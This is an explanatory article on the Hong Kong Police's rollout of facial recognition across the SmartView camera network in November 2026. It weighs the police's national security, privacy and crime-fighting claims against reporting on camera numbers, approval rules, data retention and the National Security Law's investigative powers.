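# Hong Kong Police's national security and privacy case for facial recognition in SmartView

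## SmartView and how it came to recognise faces

On Monday 16 November 2026 the Hong Kong Police Force switched on facial recognition across SmartView (銳眼), the network of public cameras it has run since 2024. SmartView could already estimate crowd sizes and read number plates, and officers could now also use it to search for a particular person by face. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) and Blick's *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026) reported the news that afternoon.

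The police have made three claims in favour of facial recognition in SmartView. In a statement to the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, they said that the camera network safeguards national security as well as fighting crime, and that the force protects the personal data it collects. Zhao (2026) reported the statement on 18 November in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*. The police chief, Joe Chow, made the third claim on 14 November, when he told reporters that facial recognition is a protection for good citizens and a check on people thinking of breaking the law. His remark appears in 香港文匯報's *逾萬支鏡頭升級 銳眼明天起能認人* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po. How far any of the three claims holds depends partly on whose cameras these are, how many there are, and what the software does with a face.

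### The cameras and who owns them

The police operate SmartView, but the government as a whole leads it. Two committees on "district governance" sit above the force, one under the Chief Secretary for Administration, the city's second-ranking official, and the other under the Chief Secretary's deputy. According to the Hong Kong Police Force's web page *SmartView*, the force chooses locations by crime rate, pedestrian flow and public order in each district. The cameras are mounted on ordinary and "smart" lampposts, government buildings and police vehicles. About 60 vehicles carried them by July 2025, according to RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025), so not all the cameras are at fixed points that residents could learn to recognise.

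At the end of 2025, more than half of the cameras in the SmartView network belonged to other departments, companies or malls. In a paper for lawmakers, the Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), the Security Bureau and the police explained why they want these third-party cameras. Before the feeds were connected, an investigator following a person or a car across the city had to find out who owned each camera on the route, ask each owner for the footage and piece it together. Once the feeds run into SmartView, the officer can search them from one place.

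Eric Leung, a senior superintendent, told RTHK that other owners' camera systems may have different specifications, so the police may have to upgrade them or install extra equipment before they can work with the police system. In July 2025 the force was in talks with the departments for transport, housing, and leisure and culture, and with the MTR Corporation, which runs the railway, about joining their feeds. The 2026 paper adds tunnels, the common areas of public housing estates, sports venues, the airport and the border crossings to the list, and four shopping malls have since agreed to join.

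Published camera counts differ mostly because some include third-party cameras and others don't. According to the Legislative Council paper, by the end of 2025, when the first phase finished, the police had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 owned by others. The total of about 11,000 fits the "more than 10,000" that the police now give. AFP's story in Blick gives "more than 5,000" because it leaves out the third-party cameras. Zhao wrongly says the police deployed all 10,000.

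The plans have grown much faster than the network:

- In January 2024 officials spoke of 2,000 new cameras, as HKFP's *Hong Kong to install 2000 more CCTV cameras in 2024* (2024) reported. The deputy chief secretary called the number of cameras in the city "relatively low".
- By December 2024 the police had put up a little over 600 and were aiming for 7,000 by the end of 2027, according to RTHK's *Police plan to put up 7,000 CCTVs in HK by 2027* (2024).
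- In October 2025 the government counted more than 4,500 police cameras in *District governance* (2025), an article on its news site.
- The current plan, from the Chief Executive's 2025 Policy Address, is about 60,000 cameras in 2028. A third phase would add 6,500 more by 2031. The Legislative Council paper puts the one-off cost of the second and third phases at HK$4.07 billion.

Progress on the current plan is hard to judge. The second phase was due to start in April 2026 and add over 20,000 cameras a year, yet in November the police were still saying "more than 10,000". That is only a minimum, so it doesn't prove a delay. 香港文匯報 also reports an intermediate target of at least 15,000 cameras by the end of 2027. If that target counts the same cameras as the final one, some 45,000 would have to be added during 2028. But the 15,000 may be only the police's own cameras, which the newspaper did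 not specify. In that case the two targets would be compatible, and about three quarters of the finished network would belong to third parties.

### What the software does with a face

Systems of this kind generally work in five steps.

1. The software scans each frame of video for a face, cuts it out and straightens it, so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions.
2. A neural network turns the cropped picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. This list is the facial template. Developers train the network on large sets of labelled photographs until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.
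3. The software compares two templates and computes a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them: for templates *a* and *b*, the score is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which reaches 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction.
4. The operator has set a threshold. If the score reaches it, the software reports a possible match, and otherwise it stays silent.
5. A person looks at the two pictures and decides whether to act. The police told the Global Times that officers review whatever SmartView flags.

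The score measures how alike two faces look, which does not establish who somebody is. Photographs of two strangers can look more alike than two photographs of the same person, if one of those two was taken at night from above. A false match occurs when the software treats two different people as the same person. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, warns that officers who treat an unchecked result as certain can arrest an innocent person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people the police want. Better software reduces this trade-off but does not remove it.

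The size of the crowd matters as much as the quality of the software. Suppose the software compares *N* passing faces with *k* wanted ones, and that any single comparison of two different people goes wrong with probability *f*. The expected number of false matches is then roughly *N* × *k* × *f*. Take 200,000 faces in a day, 50 wanted people and an error rate of one in a million, which sounds very good. That is ten million comparisons and about ten false matches a day. If one wanted person really does walk past, ten alerts out of eleven are still wrong. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and have nothing to do with SmartView's actual performance.)

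Nobody outside the force can put SmartView's own numbers into that formula. When reporters asked Chow on 14 November whether the system could recognise someone in a mask, Chow said the police would not disclose its technical details or limits because offenders could use them to escape detection. Chow added that the force could catch offenders whatever disguise they chose, 香港文匯報 reported. The secrecy makes sense for masks and camera angles, but much less sense for the rate of false matches, which would be of considerable interest to the public and of little use to offenders.

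### Searching old footage and watching for a face

*Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of the local coverage, describes the two uses that the police presented at a press briefing on 5 November.

In a retrospective search, officers look for a face in recorded footage. The police give the example of a suspect, whose facial features an officer enters to search chosen clips, cameras or hours. Officers used to do this by eye, so the software saves labour. In a live search, the software alerts officers as soon as a face they are looking for appears on camera. The police example is a missing elderly person at high risk, whose family supplies a recent photograph and authorises its use.

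The police also cited a case from a trial in October, when they entered the photograph of a person in their eighties who had left a care home and lost contact. They found the person within an hour and a half of the report. The account is believable, but a single case can't show how often the method works or how long the search would have taken without it.

The police have never confined live searches to cases like the missing grandparent, which is the gentlest example. In July 2025 Eric Leung described the same kind of alert to RTHK and mentioned "a suspect" before the missing person. The Legislative Council paper refers to "early identification" of wanted persons and of people involved in serious crime. Just before activation, Chow named criminal investigation and missing elderly people as the main uses, according to *警方銳眼AI人面辨識啟動在即 周一鳴強調成效與私隱保障並重* (2026), a report in the newspaper Sing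 Tao Daily (星島日報).

Both retrospective and live searches process bystanders' faces, because the software must compute a template of each face and compare it before ruling it out. A retrospective search is limited to footage from particular cameras and hours, while a live search covers everyone who passes the chosen cameras for as long as it runs.

A superintendent told the briefing that the police lack the computing power to run facial recognition on every SmartView camera, but that they can direct it to particular cameras and analyse those around the clock. Press accounts of the briefing differ on whether the system works 24 hours a day. The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) quoted a senior superintendent, Leung Ming-leung, who compared the technology to "thousands of eyes" working day and night, while Hong Kong Free Press reported that it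 would not operate round the clock and that an inspector or more senior officer must approve each use. The press digest reconciles these accounts by suggesting that the software does not match faces everywhere all the time but can run continuously once an officer approves a search, which seems right.

A superintendent also said that the police would activate the function, on their own or third-party cameras, only to investigate crime or find high-risk missing people. Besides this policy limit, the function is constrained by the shortage of computing power. That shortage is a budget matter and may not last, because the plan put to lawmakers in February includes more system capacity and upgraded processors.

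### The road to activation

SmartView began in April 2024 without facial recognition. In July 2025, the police gave their first public target for adding it, telling RTHK that they hoped to have it by the end of that year. Eric Leung said that many of the new cameras already had the function built in, but that the police still had to choose strategic locations and prepare the "backend", meaning the central computers and software.

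By October the date had become vaguer. NDTV's *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition* (2025) reported on 3 October that the Secretary for Security, Chris Tang, had addressed lawmakers on the subject. PhilSTAR Life quoted him as telling them that AI "will naturally be applied to people, such as tracking a criminal suspect", and that this "is something we must do". But the government was still considering resources and the choice of technology. Tang gave no timetable, and SmartView still had no facial recognition at the end of the year.

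In a television interview on 15 February 2026, Chow attributed the delay to some unresolved legal and technical issues. Chow said the force was working on the legal framework, public acceptance and how well its officers could adapt. Cheng, in *Hong Kong aims to add facial recognition to public CCTVs this year*, quoted Chow as hoping for a launch in 2026 or, failing that, in 2027. Chow sounded confident about public acceptance, saying that society had broadly opposed the cameras 20 or 30 years ago, "but times have changed", according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026).

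The expansion paper that went before the Legislative Council's security panel nine days later does not contain the words "facial recognition". It describes an "AI-powered video analytics toolbox" that the police could use to track and search for "target persons and vehicles". It also does not mention the legal issues that Chow had just raised on television, although its budget includes a privacy impact assessment, a study of how a system affects personal data. A lawmaker who had followed the news would have understood what the toolbox was for, but it would not have been clear from the paper alone.

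The police ran their trial in October and said at their briefing on 5 November that facial recognition would arrive within the month. The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026) reported the plan two days later. 星島日報's *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026) reported that Chow announced the start date on 14 November, and the function went live on 16 November. Chow had said in February that the force would tell the public before it deployed the technology, and it did so, announcing the plan eleven days ahead and the date two days ahead.

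It is less clear what became of the legal issues. Chow did not name them in February, at least as Cheng and RTHK reported the interview. In November the police addressed a related question, saying that their own lawyers and the Privacy Commissioner, who enforces Hong Kong's data protection law, had assessed the link to shopping malls as lawful. The police also said that they had based their operating procedures on an independent privacy impact assessment and on exchanges with the Commissioner's office, according to *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), the Chinese edition of the press digest. They told the Global Times that their data retention periods comply with the city's privacy laws.

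In their November statements, as the press reported them, the police asserted that the system was now lawful. They did not identify the obstacle that existed in February, or say whether a new rule, a legal opinion or a change in the system's design had removed it. They may have explained this elsewhere.

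## What the police told the Global Times on 18 November 2026

The Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. The police statement appeared in its English edition. A paper with this ownership would probably treat the police favourably, and Zhao quoted no critic of the system. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the police said these things, because most of the claims match what officers had told Hong Kong reporters on 5 November.

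Zhao paraphrased the statement without quoting a sentence of it. The police may have published the full text somewhere, but Zhao's seems to be the only version in circulation. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* reports that a search for a government press release on the November briefing found none. The police's exact words are therefore mostly missing for both the statement and the briefing, which matters when a claim depends on a word like "only" or "necessary".

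Zhao cited the police for the network's purposes, the role of AI, the rules on access and review, and the retention periods. Zhao did not cite them for the launch date, the camera numbers or the plan to connect shopping malls, and these look like the newspaper's own background. So the mistake about who deployed the 10,000 cameras is probably the newspaper's too.

Two claims are broader in the headline than in the article. The words "personal data protected" appear only in the headline, while in the article the police make narrower promises about who can search and how long they keep the data. The headline also states that the network safeguards national security, but the police say in the article that it "was designed" to do so, which describes its purpose rather than its results.

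### The four purposes and the role of AI

According to Zhao, the police said the network exists to prevent and investigate crime, safeguard national security, maintain public order, and protect lives and property. By June 2026, the Hong Kong Police Force's SmartView page already listed four similar purposes, with national security first. The page separates crime prevention from crime detection and combines public order with public safety.

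It is less clear which of these purposes of the cameras also justify a face search. At the briefing, a superintendent limited facial recognition to investigating crime and finding high-risk missing people. The statement to the Global Times added the example of a child lost in a large crowd. Zhao did not report whether the police could also run a face search purely for public order, such as to identify people at a gathering where nobody has committed an offence. The superintendent's limit would rule this out if it still applies.

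The police also said that SmartView's AI features would serve only as investigative tools, helping officers sift footage and freeing them for other work. Taken literally, that is wrong, because SmartView already uses AI to estimate crowd sizes, which is crowd management. In their February paper for the Legislative Council, the Security Bureau and the police also said that video analytics would help them "detect high-risk behaviour" at public events. The police probably meant that the software produces leads and officers make the decisions. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung had said this at the briefing, according to 森焱 (2026), in *警方「銳眼」月內加人臉識別 至少 4 商場同意接入閉路電視*, a report on a Hong Kong technology site.

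### Human review

The police told the Global Times that officers would assess anything the system flags and use other investigative methods before deciding what to do, as they do under existing procedures. This review is the main protection against false matches, and it should work best in a retrospective search, where an officer has time to compare the pictures and look for other evidence.

A live search leaves officers less time to check a match, because the person on camera is walking away. 森焱 relayed an account by the broadcaster RTHK of a robbery case from the trial period. The police used the suspect's facial features, the computer detected where the suspect appeared after the robbery, and officers made an arrest. The account does not include what they checked between the alert and the arrest. They may have stopped the suspect and asked for an identity card, which would be a sensible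 form of human review, but anyone the software had mistaken for the robber would have been stopped too.

Review also comes after the software has run. It can save a bystander from a wrongful arrest, but it does not affect whether the police should have searched a crowd for a face, which depends on the rules for starting a search.

### Who may search, and who approves it

According to Zhao, the police restrict facial recognition to a small number of trained officers, who need a supervisor's approval before each use. The police log every operation and review it for compliance.

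According to 森焱's report of the briefing, trained staff in designated posts apply to use the function, an officer of at least inspector rank decides whether to approve the request, and the police check the use afterwards. Inspectors rank above sergeants and below superintendents, and they often lead investigation teams. In the published accounts, the police have not said whether the approving officer must come from outside the team that wants the search. They also have not said how many officers have access, whether the later review covers every search or a sample, or who carries it out.

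It is also unclear how much one approval covers. Approval before each use is a fairly tight control if a "use" means one search of two hours of footage from three cameras, but if it means a live search that runs for weeks on a hundred cameras, one approval covers everyone who walks past them. The statement, as Zhao reported it, sets no maximum duration.

It also does not settle whether an approved search can continue day and night, the point on which accounts of the briefing differed. Those accounts come from the same senior superintendent, so they probably describe one arrangement rather than two police positions. According to 森焱, the police expect to be able to use all of the roughly 60,000 cameras planned for 2028 for facial recognition, though not all at once.

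At the briefing the police also described two internal tests that officers must pass before they view footage. Zhao did not mention them. As Sing Tao Headline and The Standard reported them, and *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* relayed, the questions are:

1. Is it necessary to use SmartView, or could the officer do without it?
2. Do the chosen cameras and period fit the purpose of the investigation?

These are good tests, because an officer who takes them seriously will not pull a week of footage from a whole district to solve a theft outside one shop. But neither test, as reported, concerns how serious the offence is, so an officer could pass both in a minor case where the cameras were the only lead.

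The tests also suit recorded footage better than live searches. An officer who knows when and where a robbery took place can choose nearby cameras and the hour around it, but an officer waiting for a wanted person to appear doesn't know the place or the time, so almost any camera could fit the purpose. The police may apply stricter tests to live searches, but the press reports do not describe any.

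### Footage for 31 days, facial recognition data for 180

The police told the Global Times that they would delete footage within 31 days and facial recognition data within 180 days. They said they would keep personal data in general only as long as necessary for its purpose, and for six months at most.

Earlier accounts of the briefing varied slightly. Hong Kong Free Press and Sing Tao Headline reported 30 days for footage, while HK01 and ID Tech reported no more than 31, according to the English press digest. Some outlets attributed the 180-day figure to unnamed sources, but The Star attributed it to the force, and the statement to the Global Times supports this.

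Sing Tao Headline and The Standard wrote that the police may keep data longer than 31 days when that is in the public interest, an exception Zhao did not report. Some exception of this kind is unavoidable, because few criminal trials finish within a month of the crime. The police have long handled body-worn camera footage in a similar way. In 2020 the Hong Kong Government told a lawmaker that officers keep clips with evidential value until the investigation or court case ends, and delete clips with no such value or other legitimate purpose after 31 days. SmartView's 31-day limit likewise seems to apply to footage that nobody has found a reason to keep. How much footage the police delete under that limit depends on how broadly they interpret "public interest", which the reports do not define.

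The digest relayed a Sing Tao Headline report of the police's reasons for the longer period. The police said that feature data needs very little storage space, and that a crime under investigation could be half a year or even a full year old. They also argued that a longer retention period would help investigators and be better value for money.

The point about storage is right. Suppose a facial template consists of 512 four-byte numbers, so it takes up about 2 kilobytes. A camera that sees 20,000 faces a day then produces about 40 megabytes of templates a day. Recording at 4 megabits per second, the same camera produces about 43 gigabytes of video a day, roughly a thousand times as much. These figures are plausible for such a system but aren't SmartView's own. However, the small size of the templates shows only that it is practical for the police to keep them. The argument from old cases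 is stronger, but it doesn't explain the choice of 180 days, which would be too short for a crime committed a year ago and slightly too short for one committed six months ago.

The largest gap in the statement is what the 180-day data contains. Zhao wrote only "facial recognition data". Hong Kong Free Press and The Collective HK described records such as times and locations, while ID Tech's description included photographs of faces. HK01's sources said the police can use the data to establish when, where and on which camera a person they searched for had appeared, even after the footage is gone.

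No source establishes whether this data covers only the people the police searched for or everyone who passed the cameras. *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* found no report up to 8 November that said which, and Zhao's article ten days later does not settle it.

In a hypothetical ten-day live search on the camera in the example above, the software processes 200,000 faces and finds the suspect twice. The police would have two records if they kept only the results, but 200,000 if they kept every template. Nearly all of those templates would be of people nobody was looking for, and the police could search them months later for somebody else.

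The police's reasons suggest that they keep the larger collection. If a victim reports in November a crime from July, the police can trace the suspect's movements in July only if they kept data about that face before they knew it belonged to a suspect. "Feature data" also sounds more like templates than a list of search results. But collecting data on everyone on every camera would require the software to process all the cameras all the time, and the police say they lack the computing power for that. They could still be keeping the templates of everyone who passed the cameras during an approved search.

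The difference between the two retention periods could also make human review harder. If an officer finds a match in data from four months ago, the ordinary footage was deleted three months ago. Unless the police also kept a picture of the face, as ID Tech reported, the officer would have a time, a place and a similarity score, but no image to check whether the software had found the right person.

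### What the safeguards rest on

The approval rule and the two tests appear to be internal police rules. On its SmartView page, the Hong Kong Police Force promised "comprehensive and robust" internal guidelines for supervising the system, but in June 2026 the page did not list the rank required for approval or a retention period. Officers must normally follow such guidelines, but the force can change them without a legislative vote.

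Lawmakers did not receive these rules in writing when they considered the funding. Neither the February paper for the Legislative Council nor the funding paper sent to its Finance Committee in March, after the security panel had supported the plan, contains any rule on approval, logging or retention. RTHK's *Govt seeks funding to expand CCTV system* (2026) reports that Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, said in February that the system would encrypt data and control access to it, and named facial recognition as a way to track criminals.

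| Safeguard | What it rests on | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Four purposes of the network | Published policy | The list, but not how officers apply it |
| Human review of results | Police procedure; an arrest also needs a lawful basis | Sometimes, if a case reaches court |
| Access for a few trained officers | Internal rule described to the press | No; the police have given no number |
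| Approval by an inspector or above | Internal rule described to the press | Not from published information |
| Two tests before viewing footage | Internal rule described to the press | Not from published information |
| Logging and later review | Internal rule described to the press | Not without access to the logs |
| Limits of 31 and 180 days | Periods announced by the police; the privacy ordinance has a general rule against keeping data too long | Not by the public; the Privacy Commissioner can investigate |

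Internal rules can still be good ones. Logs in particular can deter officers from looking up a neighbour or a former partner, if somebody reads them. Besides the privacy impact assessment, the police have commissioned independent security audits, and Leung told the briefing that a dedicated fibre network carries the data and that the risk of hackers stealing it is fairly low, as 森焱 reported. But outsiders cannot verify most of this. The magazine 經濟一週 commented after the briefing that the police had not disclosed further details of the privacy safeguards, the scope of data use or oversight arrangements, according to *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入*.

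Officials preferred internal rules before SmartView had facial recognition. In 2020 the Hong Kong Government told another lawmaker that internal guidelines allow only authorised officers to use departments' camera systems, and that it could not disclose details of those systems because criminals might learn from them. That reasoning, like Chow's refusal to discuss the software's limits, does not explain why the police withhold figures such as the number of face searches, how many requests inspectors refuse, or how often a reviewer finds a breach. If the police published those totals each year, the public could see whether approval is more than a formality.

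The force's SmartView page includes a link for requesting access to personal data, but the reports of the briefing did not make clear whether people can use it to see any facial recognition data the police hold about them.

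## National security as a purpose of the cameras, and the laws behind it

The police did not at first present SmartView as a national security project. Their original leaflet, *Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Televisions (“CCTVs”) Installation Scheme*, lists its purposes as preventing crime, detecting crime, and preserving public order and safety. The Chinese version has a narrower title, which describes a scheme for installing cameras at crime black spots. Neither version is dated, but both give 2,000 cameras as the first phase, so the police probably published them in 2024.

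The later SmartView page lists the same three purposes in the same words, with "Safeguarding National Security" added above them. The Hong Kong Police Force explains there how the cameras serve each of the older purposes, but not how they serve national security. It says, for example, that the cameras prevent crime by deterring street offences and help to detect it by providing leads and evidence.

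### When the purpose appeared

In the programme's first year, officials justified it almost entirely as a way to fight crime. When the deputy chief secretary, Cheuk Wing-hing, announced the first 2,000 cameras in January 2024, he asked whether criminals could escape so many cameras, HKFP reported. In July 2024 Chris Tang called facial recognition "a natural trend" that other jurisdictions had already adopted. Ma (2024) linked the plan to the rise of crimes that use AI in *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition*. That December the police measured the programme's success by the 97 cases it had helped resolve, according to RTHK.

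National security had become one of SmartView's stated purposes by 3 October 2025, when NDTV reported that the police considered SmartView necessary to safeguard it. The Standard's account of Tang's exchange with lawmakers that day about facial recognition did not mention national security. Later that month, the government's *District governance* article praised SmartView for helping with criminal cases and providing live pictures of high-risk places during typhoons.

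The National Security Law had been in force since 2020, and the 2024 security ordinance took effect in March 2024, a month before SmartView began, so a change in the law does not explain the timing. Officials may have added a phrase that had become standard. Since 2020, Hong Kong departments have put national security clauses into many ordinary documents, including the conditions for buying government land. The phrase may also reflect a plan to use the cameras in national security investigations. The police have not explained the addition, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

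The funding papers submitted to lawmakers mentioned national security only in a paragraph about buying equipment. The Legislative Council paper of February 2026 described SmartView as having "a direct bearing on national security", along with public safety and public order. The Security Bureau and the police used this to justify "direct engagement", which means negotiating with a chosen supplier instead of holding an open tender. They cited geopolitical risks to the supply chain and to information security. Their list of expected benefits included crime prevention, investigation and the management of public events, but not national security. The Legislative Council funding paper of March 2026 repeated the argument in nearly the same words.

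Tang made a similar point at the February meeting, where, according to RTHK, he called the system crucial for both Hong Kong and national security and said that geopolitics must not affect the supply of equipment. The Standard's *Security chief defends 4b hyper compressed budget for CCTV expansion* mentioned only the city's safety in its account of Tang's remarks.

This is a reasonable argument for protecting the network. A foreign intelligence service would find a citywide camera system very useful, so the government has good reason to care who builds it. But that would be true even if the police used the cameras only to catch burglars, so the argument doesn't show that the cameras themselves make the country safer.

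According to the same papers, the police plan to extend the cameras from crime black spots to major roads, "critical infrastructures" and the approaches to railway stations. Cameras in such places could help officers trace someone who had planted a bomb or sabotaged a power supply. This is a better argument, and the police could have made it to lawmakers, but neither paper includes it.

### No publicly named national security case

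Officials did not name a national security case in which they had used SmartView in any of these papers, interviews or statements. Tang told lawmakers in February that the system had helped solve nearly 900 cases, including six murders and 30 robberies. By November the police credited it with nearly 2,200 cases and more than 2,800 arrests, according to Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA* (2026). That AFP report also repeats the authorities' view that SmartView is necessary for national security, but gives no example.

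Tang came close to connecting the cameras with national security in an interview in June 2025. The Standard's *Facial recognition coming to Hong Kong streets as police expand surveillance network* reported that the cameras had helped solve over 300 criminal cases. It then gave Tang's figures of around 330 arrests, 189 prosecutions and 165 convictions in national security enforcement since 2020. The report does not attribute any of those arrests to the cameras.

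The lack of a public example is weaker evidence than it may seem. About 330 arrests in five years is fewer than 70 a year, so national security cases would make up a small share of SmartView's work even if the cameras had helped with all of them. Investigators also have reasons to keep their methods secret. But the police have publicised only six murders, and a foiled bombing would have been excellent publicity for the system. The claim that SmartView protects national security is therefore plausible for some kinds of case, but the police have published no result that supports it.

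### What counts as a national security offence

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in Beijing passed the National Security Law on 30 June 2020, and it applied in Hong Kong the same day, according to Brand Hong Kong's *Law on Safeguarding National Security in Hong Kong* (2023). The Hong Kong government's *The Law of the People’s Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), the official English translation, contains four groups of offences:

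- **Secession (Article 20).** This covers organising, planning or taking part in acts to separate Hong Kong or another part of China from the country, or to change its legal status unlawfully. The offence does not require force.
- **Subversion (Article 22).** This means using force, threats of force "or other unlawful means" to overthrow China's basic system or its central or Hong Kong authorities. Seriously disrupting the authorities' lawful work also counts, as does attacking government premises so that they cannot function.
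- **Terrorist activities (Article 24).** These include serious violence, explosions, arson and sabotage of transport or power supplies. The offender must cause or intend grave harm to society, and must aim to coerce a government or international organisation, or to intimidate the public, for political ends.
- **Collusion (Article 29).** This covers passing state secrets or national security intelligence to foreign bodies. It also covers asking or conspiring with them to impose sanctions, for example, or to rig an election in a way likely to have serious consequences.

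The leading offenders in secession and subversion face between ten years and life in prison. Inciting others to commit either offence is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Hong Kong's own legislature passed the 2024 security ordinance. Article 23 of the Basic Law, the city's constitution, requires Hong Kong to legislate against seven kinds of act that endanger national security, according to the Legislative Council security panel's 2024 report. The ordinance covers treason, insurrection, theft of state secrets, espionage, sabotage and external interference. It also replaced the colonial law on sedition.

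Sedition now includes acts, words and publications intended to bring the Chinese state system or Hong Kong's authorities into hatred or contempt. Prosecutors generally do not have to prove that the defendant intended to cause violence or public disorder. The maximum sentence is seven years, or ten if the offender colluded with an external force. The ordinance exempts people who point out the government's errors in order to have them corrected, but it is often hard to distinguish such criticism from contempt.

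The 2024 ordinance takes its definition of "national security" from mainland China's 2015 national security statute. The National Security Law does not define the term. Under this definition, national security is a condition in which the state's political system, sovereignty, unity and territory, the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development, and the state's other major interests are relatively free from danger. It also includes the ability to keep all of these secure.

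Because that definition is so broad, the stated purpose of "safeguarding national security" does little by itself to limit how the police use SmartView. "Preventing crime" at least refers to a list of offences that anyone can look up, whereas safeguarding national security, as the statute defines it, could include watching for threats to economic development. The police could fairly answer that officers must still act within their legal powers, whatever purpose the website gives.

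Street cameras would be much more useful for some of these offences than others. They could help police find someone who left a bomb at a station, but would add little to investigating someone who emailed state secrets abroad. They could also help with sedition committed in public. In September 2024 a court jailed Chu Kai-pong for 14 months over a T-shirt with a protest slogan, in the first sedition conviction under the new ordinance. Chu had worn it at a railway station, the sort of place SmartView will cover. Whether it is good for the police to find such a person more easily depends mostly on one's view of the offence.

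### The argument over the two laws

The government's main argument is that safeguarding national security is a constitutional duty. Article 3 of the National Security Law imposes this duty on Hong Kong, and Article 8 requires the police and courts to enforce the law fully. A Hong Kong Department of Justice bulletin also traces the duty to the National People's Congress decision of May 2020, which required Hong Kong to strengthen its enforcement. In *Foreword*, his introduction to the police force's 2024 review, then police commissioner Siu described the two laws as "compatible and complementary" and as a defence of the city's prosperity and stability.

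Officials also point to the protections in the 2020 law. Article 4 requires respect for human rights, including freedom of speech and assembly, and refers to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 5 contains the presumption of innocence and forbids punishment for acts that the law does not make criminal.

Critics object that these general promises accompany offences with unclear limits. Human Rights in China's *Too Soon to Concede the Future* warned that vague provisions create a risk of arbitrary decisions and restrictions on rights. The organisation also saw an opportunity for courts and lawmakers to define those provisions more narrowly. In July 2022, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the covenant, urged Hong Kong to repeal the National Security Law and to stop applying it in the meantime. When the legislature passed the 2024 ordinance,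 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, criticised its broad provisions and the speed of its passage.

Both sides can quote the National Security Law accurately. Article 4 protects rights, and a Hong Kong judge can use it when interpreting an offence. But Article 62 gives the law priority over any inconsistent local law, and Article 65 gives Beijing's Standing Committee the power to interpret it. The critics' claim that the offences are vague is hard to dismiss when subversion can involve unspecified "unlawful means" and sedition can consist of a slogan. The public therefore cannot tell from the words "national security" what officers might use SmartView to search for.

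### What Article 43 lets the police do

Article 43 of the National Security Law deals with investigations. It lets the police's national security department use every power that existing Hong Kong law gives the police for serious crimes, and adds seven measures. The Chief Executive makes the detailed rules together with the Committee for Safeguarding National Security, a body of senior officials. They issued the first set as the Hong Kong government's *Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2020). Those rules required the following approvals:

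| Measure | Who approves it | Could it involve a camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching places and electronic devices | A magistrate, by warrant; a senior police officer if getting a warrant is not reasonably practicable | Yes, if officers seize recordings |
| Taking a suspect's travel documents | A magistrate | No |
| Freezing or confiscating property | The Secretary for Security for freezing; a court for confiscation | No |
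| Removing online messages | The police commissioner, with the Secretary for Security's approval | No |
| Demanding information from foreign political organisations and agents | The police commissioner, with the Secretary for Security's approval | No |
| Intercepting communications and covert surveillance | The Chief Executive; a designated senior police officer for less intrusive surveillance | Yes, if the surveillance is covert |
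| Making people answer questions or hand over material | The Court of First Instance | Yes, if somebody holds relevant recordings |

None of the measures listed in Article 43 concerns openly installed cameras in public places. The article's opening words matter more for SmartView. Under them, if the police may lawfully search SmartView footage for a robber, the national security department may search it for somebody suspected of subversion. The law creates no separate power to do this and adds no separate condition.

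The rules on searches and handing over material may matter less for third-party cameras once they are connected to SmartView. If a shopping mall refused to hand over its recordings in a national security case, officers would need a warrant or a court order to force it. But a mall that has connected its cameras to SmartView has in effect agreed in advance, so officers can view the feed under the police's internal rules without giving the mall or a magistrate the chance to consider each request.

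The department's duties also go beyond solving crimes. Article 17 includes investigating offences, but the first duty it lists is collecting and analysing intelligence on national security. Intelligence work often starts before anybody suspects a particular offence. In November, the police announced that face searches would be limited to crime and high-risk missing people. If that limit covers the national security department, it rules out face searches purely for intelligence. The police have not publicly confirmed that the department is covered.

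### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the government used powers in the 2024 ordinance to make new regulations about Beijing's security office in Hong Kong. These did not change the Article 43 rules. The government amended those rules on 23 March 2026, in what China Daily (2026) called the first major change to them since 2020.

The best-known amendment now lets police require a person under investigation for endangering national security to provide a password or another way to decrypt a phone or other device. Refusal carries up to one year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000, according to The Standard. A false or misleading answer carries up to three years and HK$500,000, according to EU SEE's *Hong Kong amends National Security Law implementation rules to expand police powers* (2026), an alert from a group that monitors conditions for civil society. Ming Pao reported, in an article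 featured in Haldanes' *National Security Law Implementation Rules* (2026), that ordinary search warrants generally do not give the police access to passwords.

*HK police can demand passwords under national security law*, a reposted news report, quotes Urania Chiu, a law lecturer in Britain, who objected that the new powers were "grossly disproportionate" and needed no approval from a judge. The Hong Kong Government responded to criticism of the rules by saying that, "under normal circumstances", officers must get a magistrate's warrant to search a device before they can demand its password. In *Govt rejects biased smear* (2026), it added that police cannot randomly stop people in the street and demand their phones. It also argued that the rules were consistent with Article 30 of the Basic Law, which protects private communication.

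The government's account addresses the fear of random demands fairly well. It does not fully address Chiu's point, because the 2020 rules already allowed a senior officer to approve some searches without a warrant. Approval to search a phone will normally come from a magistrate, but the rules do not guarantee this.

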